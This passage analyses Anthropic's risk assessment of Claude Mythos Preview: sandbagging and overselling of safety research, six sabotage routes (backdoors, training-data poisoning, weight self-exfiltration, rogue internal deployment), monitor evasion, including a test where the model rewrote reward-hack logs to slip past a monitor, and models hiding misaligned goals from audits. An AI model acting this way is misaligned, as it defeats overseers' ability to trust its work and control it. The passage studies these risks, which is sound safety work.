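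Because the definition covers acts, it properly excludes faults that a model unintentionally passes to a successor trained on its output. But the definition looks most artificial here, since the successor ends up with the same faults whether or not its predecessor passed them on deliberately. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview its initial behaviour by training it on the written reasoning of earlier Claude models, which had in turn learned from models before them.

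### When bad work looks like an honest error

A misaligned act is hardest to distinguish from a mistake when the act is doing poor work. Anthropic's examples of sandbagging on safety research include buggy code, needlessly slow experiments, unpromising ideas and wrong answers to small questions such as what is causing a bug. Competent people make all of these mistakes even when they are trying their best. Anthropic accepts that the results may look like innocent errors, and that the behaviour is simple enough for a model to carry out without writing down any reasoning.

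The company therefore describes this kind of sandbagging in terms of frequency, with the model doing such things more often than its general ability would suggest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model introduces a serious bug in 5% of its ordinary programming tasks and 8% of its safety tasks. Over 100 tasks of each kind, the difference would be 5 bugs against 8, which chance often produces. Over 10,000 of each, it would be 500 against 800, which chance could not believably explain, though the safety tasks could still be harder.

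In an earlier exercise, Anthropic instructed versions of an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to behave oddly in various ways, and an automated auditing tool identified the odd behaviour 7 times out of 10. One of the three failures involved passive sandbagging on research, which Anthropic noted could be confused with ordinary weakness.

One of the company's two answers is that sandbagging becomes easier to notice as it becomes more dangerous. A model that spoils one task in a thousand will probably escape notice and do little harm, but researchers watch the quality of Claude's output closely and will notice if it spoils enough work to damage a research programme. This argument is persuasive for work that people can readily judge, but weaker for suggestions and interpretations, because a researcher who receives a mediocre idea cannot tell whether the model had a better one.

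Human review is the stronger answer, because a person who checks the code and repeats the important experiment will find the error without having to decide whether the model meant it. Anthropic therefore thought that, for projects that are the main priority of at least one employee, selective sandbagging was unlikely to lead to fundamentally wrong conclusions, or to more than quadruple the time needed to carry out a particular experiment or safeguard correctly.

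That upper limit is not very comforting, since a safeguard that takes four times as long may arrive after the model it was meant for. The claim also doesn't cover projects that are nobody's main priority, and Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable and people check them less.

### Redwood Research and everyday misalignment

Behaviour that is common and not secret poses a different challenge to the definition. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that current models are misaligned in a mundane way. It says that on difficult work they oversell their results, play down problems, stop early while claiming to have finished, and sometimes cheat without making this clear. The researcher would consider a human colleague who behaved this way "pathologically dishonest",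 but warns that the comparison has limits.

The evidence is mostly the author's personal experience with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the models that preceded Mythos Preview. The author gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that included reproducing the findings of a published paper. The model often skipped substantial parts and did not mention this in its output. When the author asks a model directly whether it has completed all its instructions, it typically answers right away that it has not. The author thinks this suggests that the model may have known, at some level, that the work was unfinished.

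Anthropic's staff expect Mythos Preview to oversell research results, and the company counts this among "common mistakes". Its critic agrees that models oversell but does not consider it a mistake.

The four tests help to locate the disagreement. Nobody asks the model to exaggerate, so it does so autonomously. Exaggeration is also hard to reconcile with the constitution's guidance to be honest. If the work is safety research at Anthropic, the exaggerated summary informs the company's decisions. The remaining disagreement is about whether the exaggeration creates a risk of later harm and whether the exclusion for honest mistakes applies.

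The Redwood Research post attributes the behaviour to a jumble of habits rather than coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. It says the models probably acquired these habits because training rewarded work that looked good on tasks that are hard to grade. This explanation does not exclude overselling from Anthropic's category, because the April definition does not require an intention to raise the risk. Only the exclusion of honest mistakes could do that, and a claim that a model withdraws as soon as someone questions it is a poor example of an honest mistake. However, the post acknowledges that in many of the examples it is unclear how much of the trouble is misalignment and how much is lack of ability.

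On later harm, the post argues that overselling damages safety research more than it damages work on making models more capable, because safety research is harder to check. The author thinks the difference is modest now but expects it to grow as companies fix the versions of the problem that annoy paying customers. Similarly, Anthropic admits that it does not directly train its models to do well on safety research. It trains them on a wide range of coding and machine-learning tasks, which discourages poor work on similar tasks with checkable answers, but it expects the benefit to carry over to safety research only "somewhat".

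Anthropic can reasonably reply that its staff know about overselling and check for it, and that its monitoring has caught several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. It can also point out that the post describes older models doing unusually hard jobs for long stretches without supervision. The author acknowledged this limitation and thought that the more noticeable forms of the problem might already have improved a good deal in Mythos.

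But the April update doesn't say how often Mythos Preview oversells safety research, or how much time is wasted and accuracy lost as a result. Having other AI models check the work is a doubtful remedy. The Redwood Research author found that AI reviewers sometimes accepted misleading write-ups of unfinished tasks as complete, occasionally even when told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. The author saw about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of similar difficulty, but thought it very likely to persist on work so hard to check that human experts often disagree about it.

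## Naming the routes to harm: the six pathways

A sabotage-like action could affect almost anything a model can reach, from one experiment to the servers that hold the next model. To keep the assessment manageable, Anthropic chose six specific pathways, all inside the company, and asked whether Mythos Preview would attempt each one and whether it would succeed. Each pathway ends in an intermediate event, such as a hidden flaw in the company's software, that staff can look for and sometimes undo before it contributes to a catastrophe.

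Anthropic expects the six pathways to be "sufficiently representative" of the risk, meaning that a strong case against each would give "reasonably high overall assurance" about the whole. Similarly, a student who can answer six well-chosen exam questions probably knows most of the course. Both inferences depend heavily on who chose the questions or pathways.

### How often, and how skilfully

In February, Anthropic labelled each pathway by frequency (how often a model would have to misbehave) and complexity (how difficult the hardest single act would be). In April it discussed both without assigning labels, so the February labels for Opus 4.6 are still the best guide.

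How often a model attempts sabotage matters because Anthropic can react. The company thought a handful of clear attempts could be enough for it to take a model off important work, modify it heavily or watch it much more closely. A model with a long plan would therefore have to reliably keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, avoid clumsy errors and judge how closely anyone was watching.

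Suppose, with invented figures, that monitoring catches only 2% of misaligned acts. If each act is caught or missed independently of the others, the chance that n acts all escape is 0.98 to the power n, which is about 36% for 50 acts and less than 2% for 200. Monitoring this poor would usually expose a campaign of many acts, even though it would rarely catch any given one. If all 200 acts exploited the same blind spot, the chance that they all escape would be much higher.

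Complexity matters because a model that often fails at hard tasks will often fail at hard sabotage, and a failed attempt may leave traces.

Anthropic therefore varies its evidence according to what a pathway requires. If a pathway requires difficult acts, Anthropic can base much of its case on general findings about the model's limited skill. If it requires many acts in unrelated settings, the company can rely on general findings about the model's goals. The less a pathway depends on either kind of act, the more the company needs safeguards specific to that pathway.

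### Interfering with safety research

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sorts the pathways into pairs, the first being two ways to interfere with safety research.

In diffuse sandbagging, the model repeatedly does slightly worse work than it could. Anthropic has in mind tasks where good work might eventually reduce the model's power, which would give it a motive to underperform. Besides writing buggy code and pursuing unpromising ideas, it might report fake data or offer false conclusions where staff tend to trust its judgement. The harm would come later, because safeguards would arrive late or work badly, leaving weaker defences against a stronger model.

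The February labels for this pathway are high frequency and low complexity. Acting inept whenever an easy chance comes up takes little skill. Getting the overall amount of underperformance right is harder, because the model must do badly often enough to matter without falling so far below its usual standard in other fields that someone investigates.

Anthropic thinks this is unlikely mainly because staff would have seen signs of it. Mythos Preview would have needed a very high success rate at concealment to spoil safety work on a damaging scale without being noticed throughout the company's trial use. Anthropic thinks the model is very unlikely to be that reliable, even on simple tasks.

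In February, Anthropic trusted this kind of detection less. It wrote that research areas differ a lot in difficulty and infrastructure, so it was not confident that it could spot sandbagging from unusually poor results in one area alone. The April discussion of the pathway omits this caveat and relies more on researchers' attention to the quality of Claude's work. Anthropic didn't explain why it had become more confident.

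Test scores provide some further reassurance. From one model to the next, scores on safety-related tasks have improved in much the same way as scores on tests of general ability. A model that held back only on safety would probably have broken this pattern. Anthropic gives this evidence little weight, which seems right, because a model could try hard on a test and still put little effort into real research.

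Targeted undermining would do damage through a few well-chosen acts. The model might put a damaging bug into a research system, or tamper with a small set of experiments so that they give misleading results. According to Anthropic, the model would probably target the most important experiments among those where staff have some reason to trust its contribution. It might also try to persuade researchers that an odd result was nothing to worry about. The company could then rely on a safeguard that doesn't work.

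This pathway has the opposite labels, low frequency and high complexity. Anthropic tries not to depend too heavily on any one result or line of research, and the more it relies on a finding, the more angles it examines that finding from. To lead the company far astray in a few actions, a model would have to find an important, poorly monitored opportunity and exploit it fully.

Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to have the consistent goals that would make it attempt sabotage. An unusual situation might still disrupt its normal helpful behaviour, but the company thinks such a situation is somewhat unlikely to coincide with one of the best opportunities. The model would also have to get past the people using it, the software that scans records of its work afterwards, and the review of proposed code changes. Staff could reverse most of the damage if they caught it reasonably quickly.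 Catching even a small share of attempts would probably be enough, because staff would then search for similar ones.

In February, Anthropic expected the people using the model to be especially good at catching this kind of sabotage, because researchers doing the most important work were usually present and could see the model's commands and their results. The company dropped that argument in April but didn't change its rating of monitoring. The omission makes sense for a model that does more of its work alone, and better monitoring software may have made up the difference, but Anthropic didn't say so.

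### Helping later models

In the next two pathways, a model would leave something behind for its successors, either in the company's code or in the data used to train them.

A backdoor in the code would be a deliberate security flaw that later models could find fairly easily but staff could not. A misaligned successor could use it to break into the company's systems, which would make the other pathways easier. If an engineer questioned the code, the model could offer an innocent explanation.

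Anthropic labelled this pathway low frequency and high complexity. It is difficult partly because large software systems already contain flaws, so a planted one has to help a successor much more than the flaws it would have found anyway. The planted flaw also has to be much easier for the successor to notice than for staff. A successor far better than any human at finding flaws would easily notice one that staff had missed, but it would hardly need the help. Planting a useful backdoor would therefore take a good deal of strategic thinking, many attempts, or both.

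The main argument against this pathway is again that the model seems to lack consistent goals. Anthropic ran tests that gave Mythos Preview tempting chances to misbehave while it worked on important internal code, and did not see the competent, consistently subtle misbehaviour this pathway requires. People also review the large majority of the nontrivial code used directly to develop models or run the company's infrastructure, but only some of the code used in research. Restrictions on network traffic to the internet and between groups of computers provide some protection if a flaw gets through.

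Anthropic thinks that if Mythos Preview did insert a vulnerability, it would most likely do so to get round an obstacle in some other task. The company has no evidence that the model would hide such a flaw or that reviewers would find it hard to correct.

Data poisoning is possible because Anthropic uses Mythos Preview to generate data. The model could insert training examples that lead a successor to pursue a goal Mythos Preview has chosen. This pathway covers only deliberate tampering, not traits that pass to a successor through ordinary outputs.

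Both of February's labels for poisoning are moderate. To make a successor misaligned in most of what it does, a model would have to include enough bad examples to change the successor's goals while keeping each example subtle and the suspicious total small, and these aims conflict. Poisoning a successor so that it misbehaves only in certain circumstances requires less elaborate data, but those circumstances would have to arise in real use and not in the company's tests. In April, Anthropic singled out the poisoning of future automated monitors, for which suitable data would be much easier to create. A monitor that ignored certain acts could enable several other pathways.

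Anthropic has seen essentially no sign that Mythos Preview has the goal of making a successor both misaligned and deceptive. The pathway would also require more data than the model could produce in a single working session, so the model would normally have to misbehave in several. The poisoned successor would then have to pass inspections that Anthropic expects to be stronger than today's. Researchers are developing ways to compare the internal workings of two models and to trace a behaviour to the training examples behind it.

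### Escaping oversight

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. In self-exfiltration, Mythos Preview would copy its weights, or another model's, to a server outside the company. The copy would then run there without Anthropic's monitoring and earn or steal money for more computing power. Even if the copy could not keep itself going, criminals might steal the weights from a server less secure than Anthropic's.

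Anthropic labels this pathway low frequency and high complexity, although "low frequency" applies mainly to the escape itself. Copying the weights would take a few highly suspicious acts. Continuing to run undetected would take sustained effort at tasks that were probably near or beyond the limits of Opus 4.6. In April, Anthropic made the same judgement about Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's two main reassurances are that the model has no hidden goals that would lead it to escape and that an escape would probably do less harm than most of the other pathways. Anthropic also says that catching a model trying to escape might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it.

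The second reassurance is hard to accept for this model. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of its skill at breaking into computers, and stolen weights would give that skill to people who had not agreed to any terms. Stealing Opus 4.6 would have added less risk because it was already on general sale. Crimes committed with stolen weights might count as misuse, which the assessment excludes, but the model's own act would have made them possible. By August, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic regarded self-exfiltration and rogue deployment as the likely routes to irreversible harm from use inside the company.

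The security around the weights is only weakly reassuring. A second employee has to approve access, and limits on how fast data can leave would make copying several terabytes slow and easier to notice. But the security standard Anthropic applies is meant to stop attackers without government backing and unsophisticated insiders. It does not cover insiders who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic occasionally gives Mythos Preview relatively sensitive access.

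A model could also escape oversight without leaving the company. In a persistent rogue internal deployment, Mythos Preview would start a copy of itself, with weaker safeguards, on Anthropic's systems and keep it running unmonitored. The copy might run on its own chips or use the company's existing service with special privileges. It could then pursue the other pathways with less chance of discovery. Anthropic counts a copy that lasts less than a few days as targeted undermining instead.

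Anthropic labelled this pathway moderate frequency and high complexity. The model must first escape its safeguards, then keep a copy running undetected while it does something significant. The longer the copy runs, the more new safeguards it will encounter. It would also use scarce and expensive chips, and many people at Anthropic have jobs that could lead them to notice unexplained use.

In April, Anthropic no longer relied mainly on Mythos Preview being unwilling to start such a copy. Its best remaining argument was that, even if the model started one, there was no evidence that the copy would do harm.

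### How the ratings changed

Anthropic uses the term "mitigating factors" for its reasons for thinking that a pathway will not lead to harm. It rates each one weak, moderate or strong, by how much the factor adds to the company's overall confidence. In the table, an arrow shows that a rating changed from February to April, and a single rating means it was the same in both months.

| Pathway | Frequency and complexity (February) | Lack of propensity | Monitoring or data review | Other reasons |
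|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | High, low | Strong → moderate | Weak | Limited trust in the model's work: weak → moderate. Training on similar tasks: weak |
| Targeted undermining | Low, high | Moderate | Moderate | Limited trust in the model's work: not listed → weak |
| Code backdoors | Low, high | Moderate | Moderate | Other security tools: moderate |
| Poisoned training data | Moderate, moderate | Strong → moderate | Moderate → weak | Better safeguards in future: weak |
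| Self-exfiltration | Low, high | Moderate | Moderate → weak | Limited stakes: moderate. Security of the weights: weak. Difficulty funding itself: weak → not listed |
| Rogue internal deployment | Moderate, high | Moderate → weak | Weak | No propensity for harmful use: not listed → moderate. Watch on computing power: weak |

Of the nineteen ratings that appear in both months, five fell and one rose. None of the April ratings is strong.

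For data poisoning, the argument about propensity hardly changed. Anthropic wrote in February that the pathway would need "much more" data than one session could produce, and in April only "more". The lower rating probably reflects less confidence in the general evidence, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance on its predecessor and better at some kinds of concealment. In April, Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of the six pathways. Strictly, Anthropic did not have to lower the rating for poisoning as a result, since it could be more confident that the model would avoid one pathway than that it would avoid all six.

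Anthropic's argument about sandbagging changed between February and April. In February, it relied on its finding that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to act frequently on the kind of goals that would lead to sandbagging. In April, it relied mainly on the expectation that someone would have noticed sandbagging. The other moderate factor, limited trust in the model's work, also depends on people noticing poor work. If the model were making errors that its reviewers could not recognise, both reassurances would fail.

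The rating for rogue deployment fell for a more specific reason. Anthropic thought it at least somewhat plausible that starting an unauthorised copy would help with some tasks, for instance by getting round a permission or a limit on the number of requests, and that Mythos Preview might therefore try it. So Anthropic lowered its rating for the claim that the model would not start a copy, and added a separate, moderate rating for the claim that the copy would not do harm. It also dropped February's argument that the rare situations that might prompt the model to start a copy would seldom give it a good chance to do so unnoticed.

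Anthropic lowered its rating of data review from moderate in February to weak in April, though it described the checks in almost the same words both times. Automatic filters cover much of the training data but not all of it, and staff review samples by hand. In April, Anthropic also listed types of tampering that these checks would probably miss, including tampering with the data used to train monitors, which usually gets less strict review. These gaps presumably existed in February too, in which case the earlier rating was too high. The April rating also covers monitoring of the model itself, so a broader set of protections received a lower rating.

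Anthropic had less confidence in monitoring as a safeguard against self-exfiltration because Mythos Preview was more capable than Opus 4.6. It had expected Opus 4.6 to fail visibly much more often than it succeeded, but wrote only that Mythos Preview "would not necessarily succeed on its first attempt". It also stopped counting the model's difficulty in supporting itself financially as a reason for reassurance.

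Anthropic raised the rating of only one factor. In February, it called this factor "limited dependence on AI for safety R&D", rated it weak and predicted that it would weaken further as automated research agents improved. Two months later, although the new model was more capable and people used it more autonomously, the company renamed the factor "limited trust in overall reliability" and rated it moderate.

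The new name may explain some of this. A company can give an AI most of its research and still check every important result, so it can come to depend on the AI more without trusting it more. In April, Anthropic named the checks it had in mind, including human review, validation of important results, and automated searches for bugs. It also added a claim that sandbagging was unlikely to lead to fundamentally wrong conclusions, and a restriction to projects that are somebody's main priority. These changes make the argument clearer, but Anthropic did not say that its staff had begun checking more carefully.

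### One act or many

Much of the reasoning about propensity depends on a distinction Anthropic drew from the start. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) found the evidence strongly reassuring about harm that would require long, reliable effort and evasion of detection, but less reassuring about harm that could result from one-off acts.

A model that spoils thousands of tasks must have a fairly consistent disposition to do so. Anthropic calls this coherent misalignment, where a single, broadly consistent set of misaligned goals affects most of what the model does. Tests should reveal it, because it would appear in many different settings. A single harmful act may require only context-dependent misalignment, which appears in particular situations and may otherwise be absent.

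Suppose one model misbehaves in 1 conversation in 100 and another in 1 in 100,000. In 10,000 test conversations, the first would misbehave about 100 times, but there is roughly a 90% chance that the second would not misbehave even once. Over 10 million conversations in real use, the second model would misbehave about 100 times as well. (All these figures are invented.)

Most of those 100 acts would do no serious damage, because the situation that prompted the misbehaviour would also have to offer an opportunity for it. If 1 situation in 1,000 did so, and triggers and opportunities were unrelated, the expected number of dangerous acts would be 0.1. But they may be related. A model working on its own replacement is in an unusual situation and may also have access to the systems that train its successor. The simulations in which Lynch and colleagues saw AI agents covertly change code were also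 high-stakes. Anthropic expects that rare triggers and good opportunities will seldom coincide, but accepts that they could.

In February, the ratings largely followed this pattern. Anthropic rated lack of propensity strong for sandbagging and poisoning, which require repeated acts, and moderate for the three low-frequency pathways. Rogue deployment was the exception, perhaps because it could begin with a single launch and the repeated acts would come afterwards. In April, Anthropic rated five of the six pathways moderate, so the table no longer shows that the case against repeated acts should be stronger than the case against a single act.

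One bad session could still lead to a wider campaign if the model spread its new aims or a plan to other running copies of itself. Anthropic thinks the model would struggle to do this unnoticed. It would have to use channels such as shared code or internal messages, which software or staff monitor, and recent models often struggle to write in complex codes that a monitor could not read. If a large piece of unusual information reached hundreds of copies over a few days, at least one person would probably come across it. The first attempt might also fail to spread and still reveal the problem. The likelihood of detection helps when an attack takes days or staff can repair the damage, but it does little against an act that causes lasting harm within an hour.

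A human attacker who poisoned the training data could defeat this defence. Anthropic noted in February that the poisoned data might contain detailed instructions on what to do and how to coordinate. Every copy of the model would then already have the plan, so the copies would not need to send it to each other. Anthropic doubted that such instructions would be very useful, since the model would still have to adapt to circumstances the attacker had not foreseen.

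Recklessness doesn't fit well into either category. A model can habitually force its way past obstacles in many kinds of work without having a harmful goal, so finding no such goal doesn't rule out the habit. The habit could plausibly produce a backdoor or an unauthorised copy as a by-product. It seems much less likely to lead a model to poison its successor's training data, and Anthropic also considers that unlikely.

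### Whether six pathways are enough

Anthropic says it does not believe "the space of such risks is deeply understood", so it makes what it calls a narrower claim. It claims that the listed pathways, together with others that involve similar risk factors and are addressed by similar protections, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk".

The reference to similar pathways makes the claim easier to defend and harder to test. If someone proposes a seventh route that the existing protections would stop, Anthropic can count it as similar to the first six. Only a route that those protections would miss could count against the claim, and people are least likely to have thought of such a route in advance. It is also hard to know that a list covers most of a risk without some idea of how much risk it leaves out.

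In August, Anthropic stated the assumption as a numbered claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", and gave it about two pages of a 186-page report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* found the argument for the claim unsatisfying, paraphrasing it as Anthropic having tried its best to think of pathways. The same six pathways appeared in February, April and August, which could mean that they are the right ones or that nobody has found a good way to look for others.

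The six pathways appear to leave a gap around decisions inside Anthropic. The threat statement lists harmful influence on decision-making before security flaws, but none of the pathways is mainly about advice. Some involve misleading staff, but only about research or code. Fake data and false conclusions are forms of diffuse sandbagging, and false reassurance supports targeted undermining and backdoors. In February, Anthropic had a pathway for slanted advice to governments but none for slanted advice to its own managers, who might ask a model whether a safeguard is worthwhile or whether a rival is about to overtake them. The existing protections probably would not cover this, because Anthropic expects its monitoring to work less well when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results, and advising managers is more like that work than like writing code.

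Silence about a security weakness is another difficult case. Anthropic increasingly uses Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a model's actions during training and tests. Anthropic thinks the model would be somewhat likely to fail if it tried to break out, provided it does not consistently sandbag (deliberately underperform) in this search. If the model found a serious weakness and didn't report it, reviewers would have no bad code to catch. This could count as sandbagging on safety research, but Anthropic's argument about sandbagging assumes that the model must do it very often to cause serious harm, when hiding one important weakness might be enough.

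February's labels point to the same problem, because none of the six pathways is labelled both low frequency and low complexity. By Anthropic's own rule, its general findings about the model's skill and goals would be least reassuring about a single easy act. A careless workaround that leaves a permanent vulnerability is such an act, since it takes no strategy and only has to happen once. In April, Anthropic discusses such side effects under several pathways and says it has no reason to expect the model to hide them. The difficulty of planning sabotage offers no protection against these side effects, but code review and monitoring have a fair chance of catching them if the model doesn't hide them.

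## Judging whether the model would try

Anthropic first judged whether Mythos Preview would attempt any of the six pathways, and then whether an attempt would succeed. Nobody can read the model's inclinations directly from its internals, so the company inferred them from how it had trained the model and how the model had behaved. It also had to consider whether the model could have hidden something.

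### Two kinds of misalignment

A coherently misaligned model behaves like a single misaligned agent in most of what it does. As Anthropic describes context-dependent misalignment, the model behaves more like different agents in different situations, and at least one of those agents is misaligned.

A coherently misaligned model resembles an embezzler who has his fraud in mind whichever ledger he opens, even on days when he steals nothing. It might do excellent work for months because good work served its plan. A model whose misalignment depends on context is more like a clerk who is honest except when his gambling debts fall due. Either kind of model can be careful and covert.

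Anthropic suggests a rough measure of coherence: the share of all possible inputs that would trigger misaligned computation. If a very simple model could receive only 1,000 different inputs and 900 of them triggered misaligned computation, its coherence would be 0.9. At the low extreme, only a single prompt would trigger it, and only occasionally.

Nobody can calculate this share for a real model, because that would take what Anthropic calls "perfect interpretability", a complete ability to read what goes on inside the model. The measure also counts every input equally, whether it is a request for a recipe or a request to help train the model's replacement. A model that schemed only when asked to help train its replacement would score very close to zero, even though those few inputs matter far more than the rest.

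Anthropic considers coherent misalignment more dangerous than misalignment that appears only in rare situations. A model that is misaligned nearly everywhere will still be misaligned when a rare and valuable opportunity comes along, such as an important safety experiment that nobody is watching closely. It can also take many small steps in different places that add up to something serious. A model that misbehaves only in rare situations can still help check other models, provided they don't all fail in the same situations.

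Coherent misalignment is also easier to find because it affects the model's behaviour in many situations. Testers are more likely to trigger it, and the model may then reveal it in its written reasoning or misbehave when given a staged opportunity. A very thorough audit could miss a narrow fault because the model would be behaving well, without pretending, on almost everything the auditors tried.

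Coherent misalignment is easier to find than a narrow fault only if the model is bad at hiding it. Such misalignment would come up often in training, which penalises open misbehaviour, so a model that was still misaligned afterwards would probably have learned to look harmless. Auditors might then trigger the misalignment hundreds of times and see nothing wrong. A narrow fault may never have come up in training, in which case the model would not have learned to disguise it.

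Much of Anthropic's case therefore depends on what the model can conceal. The company treats its audits mainly as evidence about coherent misalignment. For narrow misalignment, it relies more on what staff and monitoring software detect during real work.

### The fork

Anthropic saw no evidence of coherent misaligned goals in Mythos Preview. Apart from the model's habit of taking reckless steps to finish a task, it found no propensity that would significantly raise the risk. It reasoned that one of two things must then be true:

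1. The model has no unknown propensities that would raise the risk.
2. The model has such propensities, but either (a) it deliberately hid them, or (b) the assessment did not bring them out often enough or clearly enough for anyone to notice.

The word "unknown" is important. Anthropic already knew about the recklessness, so the first branch can be true of a model that is reckless.

To hide dangerous propensities, as in 2a, the model would have had to do so in every kind of test and throughout weeks of ordinary work. Anthropic found Mythos Preview somewhat better than earlier models at acting covertly, but still unreliable at it. Anthropic was therefore moderately confident that the model had not hidden any such propensities.

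This is somewhat circular, because a model trying to hide its goals would also have a reason to do badly on tests of its ability to hide them. Anthropic could not rule this out, but thought the model was unlikely to calibrate its failures this well without some sign of it in its reasoning.

For 2b, Anthropic accepts that some risk remains, since no assessment can cover every situation a model might meet. It expects a backdoor planted by poisoning the training data to be especially hard to catch. It is reassured mainly by having watched the model do real work inside the company. That work probably included opportunities for all six pathways, so any relevant misalignment had a good chance to appear. Anthropic thinks the remaining risk comes from changes in how staff use the model, such as a new software tool that puts it in situations nobody has observed.

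That addresses the concern about frequency better than the concern about clarity, because staff could have seen sandbagging many times and mistaken it for innocent errors.

Anthropic judged the first branch "significantly more likely" than the second, and had "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview has no unknown propensities that would raise the risk. It was also moderately confident that the model would not attempt any of the six pathways. That is a stronger claim, because the model's known recklessness could, in an extreme case, amount to a pathway by itself. Anthropic said it was less confident than it had been about earlier models because of this possibility and the model's greater ability.

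### Experience with earlier models

Before looking at any test results, Anthropic had a "moderately strong prior belief" that its training process would not produce a model with coherent misaligned goals. It based this belief largely on previous models.

Anthropic believes that Opus 4.6 and its predecessors could not have reliably hidden coherent misaligned goals across so much use, including in high-stakes situations. Nobody saw the warning signs that such goals would have produced, so Anthropic concludes that those models probably didn't have such goals. It concludes that Mythos Preview probably doesn't have them either, because it came out of a broadly similar process.

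Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a news article on the release, calls this argument weak and notes that Anthropic partly agrees. The company gave it "less overall weight" than before because the gap in ability between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger than between earlier releases. The larger gap weakens the argument's second step, because a much more capable model may have picked up things in training that its predecessors could not. The first step is unaffected, since what people learned about Opus 4.6 remains true.

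Anthropic maintains that there is still a valid argument from continuity with earlier models, based on the aspects of development most relevant to alignment. It redacted some text at this point, so outside readers cannot tell which similarities it has in mind. It also says continuity would not protect against poisoned training data, since an attacker could corrupt one model without affecting its predecessors.

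The first step will also get weaker. A clean record is much weaker evidence about models that can hide their intentions than about models that would have given themselves away. Anthropic describes the extreme case, in which a model decides it must not be caught and so does nothing suspicious for many months after release. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 or any weaker model, because it would have expected some less successful attempts first. But if models become good enough at concealment, the clean record of earlier models will be weaker evidence about each new one.

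Experiments provide some independent support. Anthropic deliberately tried to produce misaligned models and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily lead to coherent or subtle misalignment. But the study used versions of Claude Sonnet 4. Because Mythos Preview is much more capable, Anthropic has limited confidence that the result applies to it.

### Evidence from training

Anthropic lists five ways training could accidentally produce a misaligned model. They differ in whether anyone could see the problem in the data from post-training, the stage after the model first learns from a large body of text.

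| Source of misalignment | How it arises | Visible in post-training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Training rewards the bad behaviour itself, such as cheating on a programming test | Yes |
| Emergent | Training rewards a mild fault, which develops into different and possibly worse behaviour | Yes |
| Pretraining | The model learns the behaviour from the initial text, and later training doesn't suppress it enough | No |
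| Proxy | The examples look harmless one at a time but are unbalanced as a set | No |
| Deceptive | The model reasons in a misaligned way that nobody can detect, and deliberately behaves well in training | No |

Anthropic considers direct and emergent misalignment especially likely in models as capable as today's, and its training checks can detect them. It expects pretraining and proxy misalignment to be less severe, since it sees no reason why faults acquired in these ways should be consistent or strategic. Such faults do occur, however, and Anthropic traces an earlier problem, in which Claude models resorted to blackmail, to pretraining.

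Deceptive misalignment is a difficult case because, by definition, a search of the training data cannot find it. Anthropic argues that a misaligned pattern of behaviour would probably leave at least some detectable signs in models at this level, but does not expect this always to be true.

Before training began, Anthropic checked the environments for scoring rules that a model could cheat and for instructions that didn't match what the scoring rewarded. It found and fixed many faults, but it knows it missed some, and it has not measured how well the check works. In a separate review, Anthropic looked for environments that might teach a model to seek power. It rated whether each task rewarded goals extending far into the outside world, and whether gaining influence or resources would help the model score well. No environment rated highly, and staff who read the highest-rated ones found nothing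 concerning.

During training, Anthropic used software to check the model's attempts at tasks for bad behaviour. It tested a key component of this software on examples it already knew to be bad. The component reliably flagged every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment. It also flagged about 90% of the reward hacks often enough that staff would have treated them as a severe issue.

The company then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of reward hacking so that they would be harder to detect. With one try at each, the model lowered the detection rate but never got a hack below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 tries, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40% of the hacks below the threshold. Anthropic regards the second test as unrealistically harsh. The company does not train the model against this monitor, so the model would not normally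 be able to practise evading it.

These are good results for faults that people already know how to describe, but the serious recklessness that Anthropic later found in Mythos Preview was not one of those faults. The April update quotes the system card as saying that the company was not aware of the level of risk when it first used the model internally. Monitoring had shown some loosely similar reward hacking, but it was unclear what that would lead to in real use. Anthropic now thinks the recklessness came mainly from training that generalised in an unintended way, and says it would not expect to see direct evidence of that in the training data.

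That explanation is plausible, but it makes the training evidence a weaker guide to the model's propensities. The checks did not predict the one dangerous habit the company later discovered. Anthropic still rates the protection from its training process as "moderately strong" for the six pathways. This rating is easier to accept for coherent goals than for unexpected habits, because Anthropic saw no sign of coherent goals during training or afterwards.

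### The scoring error and the independence of the tests

A technical fault exposed the model's written reasoning to scoring code in about 8% of episodes. This is relevant to the fork at 2a because the case against deliberate hiding assumes that a scheming model would reveal its scheming in that reasoning.

The fault affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the scoring involved preference models, AI models that rate how good a response is. Anthropic doesn't know whether the fault significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were trained with the same fault, so comparing Mythos Preview with them cannot show what difference the fault made.

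Even without the fault, the model's reasoning would have been under some pressure to look good. Mythos Preview learned from the reasoning of a line of older Claude models, and Anthropic says that line goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

A model could also learn to pass the tests without behaving any better. Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview on its alignment tests or build close copies of them for training. When an audit or a monitor reveals a fault, staff write a simple test that reproduces it. They then make training data of a different kind, check progress against the simple test, and save the audit itself for later.

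This is sound practice, and Anthropic judges the risk of such overfitting to be low. But if staff repeatedly fix the faults that an audit can find, the faults that survive from one model to the next will tend to be those it cannot find, even if nobody trains on the audit.

Claude models did much of the scoring and monitoring, and might in principle have covered up for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading records themselves, and chose a substantial minority of those records by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores. They found few important problems that the models had missed, and no signs of tampering. They also saw nothing concerning in small trials where a model acting as monitor could have overlooked misbehaviour by another copy of itself, though another Claude model did most of the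 grading and the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

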